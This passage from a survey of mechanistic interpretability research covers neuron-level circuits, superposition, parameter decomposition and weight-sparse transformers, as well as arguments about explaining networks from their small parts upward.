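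*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that, over 60 prompts on GPT-2, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers. The J-lens is not quite meant for this task, since it averages over everything the model might say later, but the result is a reason not to assume that it works on every model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, avoid some of the noise by sorting activations into clusters, calculating a separate Jacobian for each, and combining them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. In their tests, the new version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

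### Circuits built from neurons

The case for returning to neurons began when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) noted, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that previous studies had compared SAE features with the *outputs* of MLP layers. By that point the model has multiplied each activation by its outgoing weights and summed the results, so the individual neurons are no longer visible. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before this mixing.

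Their task was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by influence, kept the top ones and applied mean ablation to the rest. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference survives:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with every neuron ablated) / (preference of the intact model − preference with every neuron ablated).

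If the right verb outscores the wrong one by 5 points in the intact model, by 4.5 with the circuit alone and by 0 in the fully ablated model, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure checks that little of the intact model's 5-point gap remains when researchers remove only the circuit.

Circuits made from activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made from SAE features. The ranking method caused the remaining difference. Arora and colleagues switched to the method used in attribution graphs, which multiplies each neuron's activation by its effect in a linearised copy of the model. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. These circuits matched those made from SAE features without training a second network or adding error terms.

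They also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons, in the chat version of the same model. The method picked out 257 influential neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Changing the strength of each group affected the answer as expected, except for the "state" group. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

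Matching steps appeared in two different models with two different kinds of unit, which is good evidence that the steps are real. However, someone who knew which groups to look for had to pick 23 neurons out of 257. We also learn little about superposition from this result, because a neuron that helps with capitals here could do something unrelated in other texts.

### Are neurons already clean?

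In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread out into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature in those neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combination, and Cammarata now says that none does.

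The essay drew attention well outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated features together, the smallest networks should instead have had the most tangled neurons. This is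 evidence against superposition as the explanation for that classifier, to the extent that we can trust people's judgement of what is "easy to interpret". The question remains open for language models, which have to store far more information.

For those, Cammarata offers a rougher estimate from preliminary audits of the neurons in Qwen3-32B:

- about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
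- about 7% have two related jobs;
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

Recursive generalisation is an alternative theory in which a neuron grows offshoots during training, as a tree grows branches. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. But a determined person can find a chain of association between almost any two ideas. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training, which helps, but the 90% figure also depends on how easily the same auditors could link concepts paired at random.

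Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the definitions used. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so it has one function or several depending on which responses the auditor counts. Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough guide and cautions against relying on it too heavily.

### How many neurons matter at once?

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in a layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

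They call this effect modest, but on the Chinchilla curve a 2.9% rise is about what a developer would get by training with a fifth to a sixth of the compute, though Qwen's own curve will differ. The weak activations therefore do something useful, even if no single one matters much.

A low share of active neurons is consistent with superposition, because superposition depends on features being sparse. A neuron that responded to two unrelated concepts, each present in one text in a thousand, would still be inactive nearly all the time.

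Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with much larger effects than the others. A few did have several, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

In the other study, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used it to make predictions. One neuron, for example, was described as firing on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality of wealth. With such descriptions, the second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random, and few random passages mention the top 1%. Simulating the activations token by token was harder. For strong activations, the only ones this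 result covers, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off that the researchers considered repairable.

### What does a neuron add?

Most of the early evidence against neurons as units of explanation concerned the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. They translated these vectors into words with the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

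One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John". It fires in a question about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks highly polysemantic if judged by the inputs that activate it, and an automatic description of those inputs doesn't mention the name, but it has a single effect on the model's output.

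In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is more direct evidence about superposition than a count of active neurons. If unrelated features shared a neuron, its fixed vector would have to include part of each, so the neuron would add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. However, Shone and Dunlap's method depends on the J-lens, so it could miss a second concept that has no single-token name.

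They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons at different depths. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, including coherent triggers, a short description and a single causal role, and notes that a unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron is an example. An estimate that 90% of neurons have one function and an audit that finds almost none interpretable may be based on different tests, as well as different models and tools.

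### Larger models use more neurons

All of the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. To see whether they hold more widely, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, for instance, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up:

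| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This doesn't show that any neuron has more than one meaning, since a larger model may just use more knowledge for each word. But it does limit how useful neurons are as explanations, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction. Choosing between "is" and "are" took only about 200 neurons, so neurons look much more promising for answering a narrow question than for fully explaining the model's output.

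The 7.8% figure also looks less impressive because it excludes a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Including that expert's neurons raises the share kept to about 18%, or 12% when all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The study did not include this check for the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

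In *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that behave alike in separately trained models, including language models of up to 30 billion parameters. Larger models had more of these shared neurons, and the shared neurons were more selective, but they made up a smaller fraction of the total. The rest still responded to a scattered range of inputs, so an average over all neurons can hide the difference between the two groups.

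The text used to test a description matters as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a good explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and calls for testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A neuron that looks like a Colorado detector in ordinary web text might do something else on these inputs. Tigges and colleagues looked for such unexpected behavior by having a model write text that would activate a neuron as strongly as possible. This text often activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, but the method starts from the neuron's description, so it is better at confirming the known trigger than at finding another.

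### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if every neuron represented a single feature, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons each add a vector to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that stream can be at right angles to one another, so most of the neurons' vectors must overlap with others.

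Linsefors doubts that the neurons are in superposition too, because the interference would add up to too much noise, and correcting it would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Another reason for this doubt is that a method for decomposing a model's weights found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. On this view, the dispute about neurons does not affect the main use of SAEs on the residual stream.

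Directions in the stream may not have fixed meanings. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also made two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. If neurons worked like this, a neuron could mean one thing when it fired weakly and another when it fired strongly, even though its outgoing weights stayed the same. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, so it is unclear how often ordinary neurons behave this way.

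## How can the parameters themselves be divided into working parts?

Correct labels for every neuron and learned feature would show what a model represents at each step, but not how its weights turn one step into the next. A transcoder doesn't show this either, because it may get the same outputs as the layer it replaces by a different calculation. In a plain-language summary of its own alternative, Goodfire says that reading a model's "thoughts" doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. Without knowing what the weights do, researchers struggle to edit them precisely or to predict how the model will handle unfamiliar text.

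Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used pieces that were each as large as the whole network, so it took a lot of computing resources. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), used much smaller pieces and tested them with random ablations, mostly on toy networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced many of the random ablations with deliberately damaging ones and applied the new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a small language model.

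### Splitting a matrix into pieces

A weight matrix W turns a list of incoming numbers x into a new list, Wx. VPD decomposes each matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices. Each rank-one matrix has a read direction v and a write direction u, and it outputs u multiplied by the dot product v·x. The outgoing weights of a single neuron are a special case, since they read only that neuron's activation and write a multiple of one fixed vector.

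Here is a two-by-two matrix split into two such pieces:

| | Reads | Writes | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Piece 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −2) | (−1, 1) |
| Sum, W | | | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |

For the input (1, 1), W outputs (2, 4). Piece 1 reads 1 + 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4), which is the full output. Piece 2 reads 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing. The calculation uses all four weights in W, but only piece 1 contributes to the output.

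There are many other ways to split W. Its two columns, for example, are also rank-one pieces that add up to W, but the input (1, 1) needs both of them. VPD therefore looks for pieces that meet four requirements:

- they add up to the original weights;
- any one input needs as few of them as possible;
- the output stays the same when unneeded pieces are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination;
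- each piece is as simple as possible.

A leftover matrix meets the first requirement by making up any difference between the pieces and the original. Training keeps this matrix small and treats it as always removable.

For the second, a separate network estimates the causal importance g of each piece at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that it can do without it. Training pushes these values down, then checks them by multiplying each piece by a mask,

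m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on. A piece with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.5 any strength from 0.5 to 1.

For the input (1, 1), piece 1 should have g = 1 and piece 2 should have g = 0. If r is 0.3, piece 2 shrinks to 30% of its size and the matrix's rows become (1.6, 0.4) and (1.7, 2.3), which still outputs (2, 4). If the network wrongly gave piece 1 an importance of 0 as well, the output would shrink to (0.6, 1.2), and training would raise that importance again.

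The importance network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it was used on. The pieces come from the language model's original weights, but the quickest way to learn which ones matter for a new sentence is to run this larger network, which nobody has explained. Researchers can at least check its predictions through ablation.

A rank-one piece is simple, but it can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece did one job when its reading was strongly positive and another when strongly negative. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is needed. In a batch of eight tokens, a piece needed on four of them adds 4 log₂5 ≈ 9.3 to the penalty, while splitting it by job into two pieces, each needed on two tokens, adds only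 2 × 2 log₂3 ≈ 6.3.

### Why the ablations have to be adversarial

Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for the next word and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that switches off all the apparently unneeded pieces at once would discard both. The third requirement prevents this mistake because removing either piece alone changes the score by 5.

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces, so SPD chose each r at random. This detects a single cancelling pair fairly often, since the pair contributes an error of 5(r₁ − r₂), typically about 2 in size. With 100 such pairs, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 20, while the worst combination gives an error of 500. Random tests can therefore greatly underestimate a decomposition's worst-case error.

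VPD adds an optimiser that adjusts the r values to make the output as wrong as possible, while training adjusts the pieces and their importances to reduce that error. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this optimiser, adversarially chosen ablations could make the predictions worse than random guessing.

An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. In a network with superposition, unused circuits each add a little noise, and this noise mostly cancels. An adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise was negative, so that the remaining noise added up and even a good decomposition failed. When evaluating the pieces, the researchers therefore made the adversary use the same r values for every text in a batch, so it had to find faults that affect many texts instead of exploiting the noise in one.

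### Decomposing a small language model

The target was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The researchers decomposed 24 matrices with 28 million parameters in total, leaving out the ones that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but training used only about 10,000, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

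To see how much of the model the pieces capture, the researchers ran it without the leftover matrix and with different pieces switched on. They compared each result with the original model's own training history:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of original training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
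| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

About 2% of the pieces in use match the model's quality 12% of the way through training. That is a large loss, but one of the best SAEs of 2024 did no better when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaces nearly every matrix. The comparison is rough because the two models differ greatly in size.

With the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way on the same model. This held under three ways of counting active parts. But VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match one layer at a time. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best of them did better than VPD. One raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

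These transcoders can learn from the original model's activations or from activations that earlier transcoders have already distorted. Those that learned from the original activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received distorted ones, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all tests. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each layer does.

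VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features on a test of interpretability, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. In the test, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a piece from several that did. VPD also avoided splitting broad features into ever narrower ones. When the maximum number of pieces varied eightfold, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the 10,000 above), while transcoders used nearly all the features they were allowed.

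Repeating the decomposition with different random starting values only partly reproduced the same pieces. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the best-matching write directions in two runs had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders and 0.13 for untrained pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case these pieces are only one possible set of working parts.

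### Attention spread over several heads

Parameter decomposition has its clearest advantage in attention. Transcoders were designed for MLP layers, and researchers usually study attention heads one by one, even though several heads may share a computation.

In each head, one matrix turns the current token's vector x into a query, and another turns an earlier token's vector y into a key. The dot product of the two determines how much attention the earlier token gets. If both matrices are sums of pieces, the attention score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query piece and a key piece:

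(v_q·x) × (u_q·u_k) × (v_k·y).

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the pieces. The middle factor measures how well the pieces match in that head, and in this model the match also depends on the distance between the tokens.

In the second layer, one query piece is needed on 97% of tokens and one key piece on nearly all of them. The two match best at short distances in several of the layer's six heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect. The same query piece also directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text by working with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some linking words. Each behaviour is spread across several heads, so someone studying a single head would have found only a fragment of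 it.

### "The princess lost her crown"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To find the circuit responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that kept this prediction intact. They found 6 pieces when they simply switched off everything else, and 150 when they used adversarial ablations.

| What happens to the other pieces | Probability of "her", 6-piece circuit | Probability of "her", 150-piece circuit |
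|---|---|---|
| All switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is easy to understand. One pathway detects that "princess" is female in the first layer, and attention in the last layer carries this information to the next token. Another pathway detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it. Removing the last piece of the "princess" pathway from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so the model's prediction depends on that pathway.

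But the six pieces are far from a full explanation. They give "her" a higher probability than the intact model does, because they leave out the computations that favour other words. An adversary needed only four steps of optimisation to make the prediction collapse. The 150-piece circuit holds up much better, but the researchers traced only its two strongest pathways.

They think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, which tests a circuit by ablating everything else at once. The subject-verb circuits of about 200 neurons passed this kind of test, which can't reveal neurons whose effects cancel each other out.

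The corresponding circuit for "The prince lost his crown" shares 95 of the 150 pieces, at the same positions in the sentence. A six-piece version of this circuit predicts "his" even when the sentence is about a princess, which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns.

### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The researchers tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ":-(". They found a piece in the third layer that activates on the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score for "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". A simple rule that raised the score for "o" after every colon would not have worked, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

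The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers also trained low-rank adapters, which are small adjustments to the same matrix, to produce the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons, so the result shows that such edits are possible, not that they usually work. Manual edits may be most useful when there are few examples to train on.

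Ordinary training can also be restricted to chosen pieces. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, performance improved immediately when the author switched from training a group of pieces to training just the one whose label mentioned only German.

### Can explanations of single predictions be added together?

An attribution graph explains one prompt, and a thousand of them may not combine into an explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explanations made of VPD pieces can combine. Suppose one input needs the set of pieces S₁ and another needs S₂. On the first input, the pieces found only in S₂ are unneeded, so by the third requirement they can be on or off without affecting the output. The same is true of the pieces found only in S₁ on the second input. A network containing both sets should therefore handle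 both inputs, and adding more inputs would build an explanation of the whole model out of the network's own parts.

Without this requirement, a decomposition of the two-by-two matrix could contain two identical copies of piece 1, one used only for the input (1, 1) and the other only for (2, 2). The leftover matrix would subtract the extra copy, so everything would still add up to W. Each copy would give the right answer on its own input, but with both switched on, the input (1, 1) would give (4, 8) instead of (2, 4). A decomposition like this could have a separate piece for every training example and reproduce every output, yet reveal nothing about how the network works.

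The argument is sound if the third requirement holds, but in practice it holds only partly. The researchers measured how far adversarial ablations moved the model's predictions from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical:

| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
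| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would give a loss of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the predictions are worse than guessing uniformly. Combining the pieces needed for real inputs is a much less severe test, and the loss of 2.84 with random strengths suggests that typical combinations do little harm. But nobody knows how much robustness adding up the pieces requires, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition has enough.

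A second difficulty is that each explanation is incomplete even on its own. The graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a given prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. The missing part is mostly what happens at the neurons, where many pieces feed into the same nonlinear function. Early measurements suggest that most pairs of pieces interact little there, although the researchers describe their measure as crude.

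The method also depends on pieces being unneeded most of the time. A commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the circuits people most want to find, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. A respondent conceded that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token, but expected the problem to be much more manageable for circuits that are sometimes off.

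### Training a network with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

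The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit from the intact model badly damaged performance on the task.

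The circuit for closing quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

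A circuit for closing lists provides a better test, because it led to a prediction. The model has to choose between one closing bracket and two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the explanation may apply beyond the sparse model.

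Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If that ratio held at Chinchilla's scale, a sparse model trained with Chinchilla's compute would have a loss of roughly 2.17 to 2.35 instead of 1.97. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

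Even in small circuits, a part can have more than one meaning. In the more complicated tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models, but one weight can still contribute to several circuits in different ways.

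VPD has the advantage of explaining a model that already exists. To do something similar with sparse models, Gao and colleagues trained one alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers. The researchers suggest that training a bridged sparse model for a frontier model might be feasible if it used only a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusals.

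## Why do local methods start from parameters and layers and work upward?

Sparse training and parameter decomposition are both based on the assumption that an explanation of a network should begin with its small parts. Some researchers include this assumption in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. In the forum discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt describes it as generally matching low-level components, such as neurons or circuits, to the components of an algorithm that people can understand, and "then working upward to build an overall understanding".

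"Upward" here means from a fine description to a coarse one, not from the first layer to the last. Many analyses start with an output, such as the word "Austin", and trace it back through the layers to the parts that produced it. This still counts as working upward, because the researcher explains the output by combining what the parts do.

### The original case for zooming in

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared neural networks to living tissue before the microscope. Most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. *Zoom In* asked what would happen if people instead spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and weights.

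"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presents three claims as speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper models this list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. It describes the evidence for its own third claim as anecdotal, such as the curve detectors found in several well-known image classifiers.

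Olah and colleagues started small mainly because small claims are easier to test. It is hard to make a claim about a whole network's behaviour that is both precise and reliably true. But someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if its weights change, and will find out quickly if the prediction is wrong. Olah and colleagues accepted that a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the model, but hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about the model down into claims about circuits.

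There are other reasons for starting with the parts, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

### Do the parameters explain what they determine?

The simplest argument for starting with parameters and layers is that the parameters and architecture together determine the network's output for every input, so the explanation of that output must be somewhere in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can also read every weight, change it and run the network again.

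What determines a behaviour need not explain it. The positions and speeds of a gas's molecules determine its pressure, but listing them wouldn't explain why the pressure doubles when a piston halves the volume at constant temperature. It doubles because molecules hit each patch of wall twice as often, which is true of almost any arrangement of molecules. And if researchers should start with the parameters because they determine behaviour, then by the same reasoning they should start with the training data, because the data, the code and the random seed together determine every parameter.

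*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats neural networks as a prime example of the pitfalls of reductionism. Researchers know every weight and operation in a network, which is like a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell, but they still don't understand the network.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much a researcher can learn from complete access to a system. They chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, because engineers understand it at every level. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so researchers could simulate it and read the state of all 3,510 transistors at any moment. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulated chip and applied standard neuroscience methods as though it were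 a brain.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the screen | Some responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
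| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that looked like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products |
| Infer which regions influence which | Several real connections | It missed others, such as the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | The signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

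A "*Donkey Kong* transistor" could be part of an adding circuit that the other two games didn't need. The experiment covered only the start of each game because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play.

The study is strong evidence that full access does not lead to understanding by itself. It is weaker evidence for starting with large-scale patterns, since two coarse methods, averaging over regions and reducing the activity to six patterns, also failed. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can come much closer to this with a language model, for instance by giving it thousands of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

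Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a unit that does arithmetic on the contents of registers. At the top level, engineers describe the chip with hardly any mention of transistors. Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who already understood binary numbers might be able to find an adder by searching for one.

The blog post *Mechanistic interpretability is necessary, but not sufficient, for understanding how LLMs work* (2023) makes a similar complaint. It accepts that researchers need to identify the low-level parts, but questions whether anyone could work out the plan of a Gothic cathedral from a catalogue of its stones, beams and hinges. It also borrows Steven Pinker's example of an odd metal gadget in an antique shop that makes no sense until the shopkeeper says that it pits olives.

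The cathedral comparison is a little unfair, because a network's weights also record how its parts connect. This makes them more like a standing building than a pile of stone, and an engineer could calculate what a buttress holds up. The olive gadget is a better objection, because someone could understand its mechanism perfectly and have no idea what it was for. Nanda and colleagues, too, knew that their network was adding numbers before they found the circles.

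### Joining explanations of separate layers

Local methods also start with the parts because layers build on one another. If researchers know what one layer's neurons detect, they can use that to interpret the weights leading to the next layer.

The best early example is the circuit for detecting curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how researchers worked it out. They first found neurons in an early layer that responded to curves at particular angles, then followed the connections back towards the input. The first layer detects simple edges. Later layers combine these into short line segments, then lines and rough curves, and finally clean curves. The last step is visible in the weights. Each curve detector has positive weights from rough curve detectors laid out along the arc it detects, and negative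 weights from detectors with the opposite orientation.

The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, and the explanation takes a few sentences. To test the explanation, one of the researchers wrote a replacement circuit by hand, choosing every weight to match it. The replacement responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning that a wrong explanation would very probably have failed it.

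Olah and colleagues found a longer chain, a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. It has one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and both feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

But errors can build up when explanations of individual layers are chained together. If each explanation captured 95% of what its layer did, and these fractions multiplied, the explanations would together capture about 77% over five layers and only 19% over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons with several meanings also make chaining harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

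The curve circuit shows that chaining can work over a few layers with fairly clean neurons, but not that it would work through an entire language model.

### Looking past the behaviour

We can't always identify a network's mechanism from its behaviour alone. The two networks for |x| gave identical outputs, and the clock and pizza algorithms gave the same answers to sums. This is a good reason to look inside a network, but not to start with its smallest parts. The clock and the pizza are easier to tell apart by their geometry than by their individual weights.

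Behaviour is still relevant. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends studying where a model fails, because different algorithms tend to fail in different places, as with the weakened pizza network.

A more practical argument is that researchers who understand a model's mechanism can predict what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A method that highlights the important part of an image would highlight the label, but wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Inside CLIP, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes it possible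 to predict others like it.

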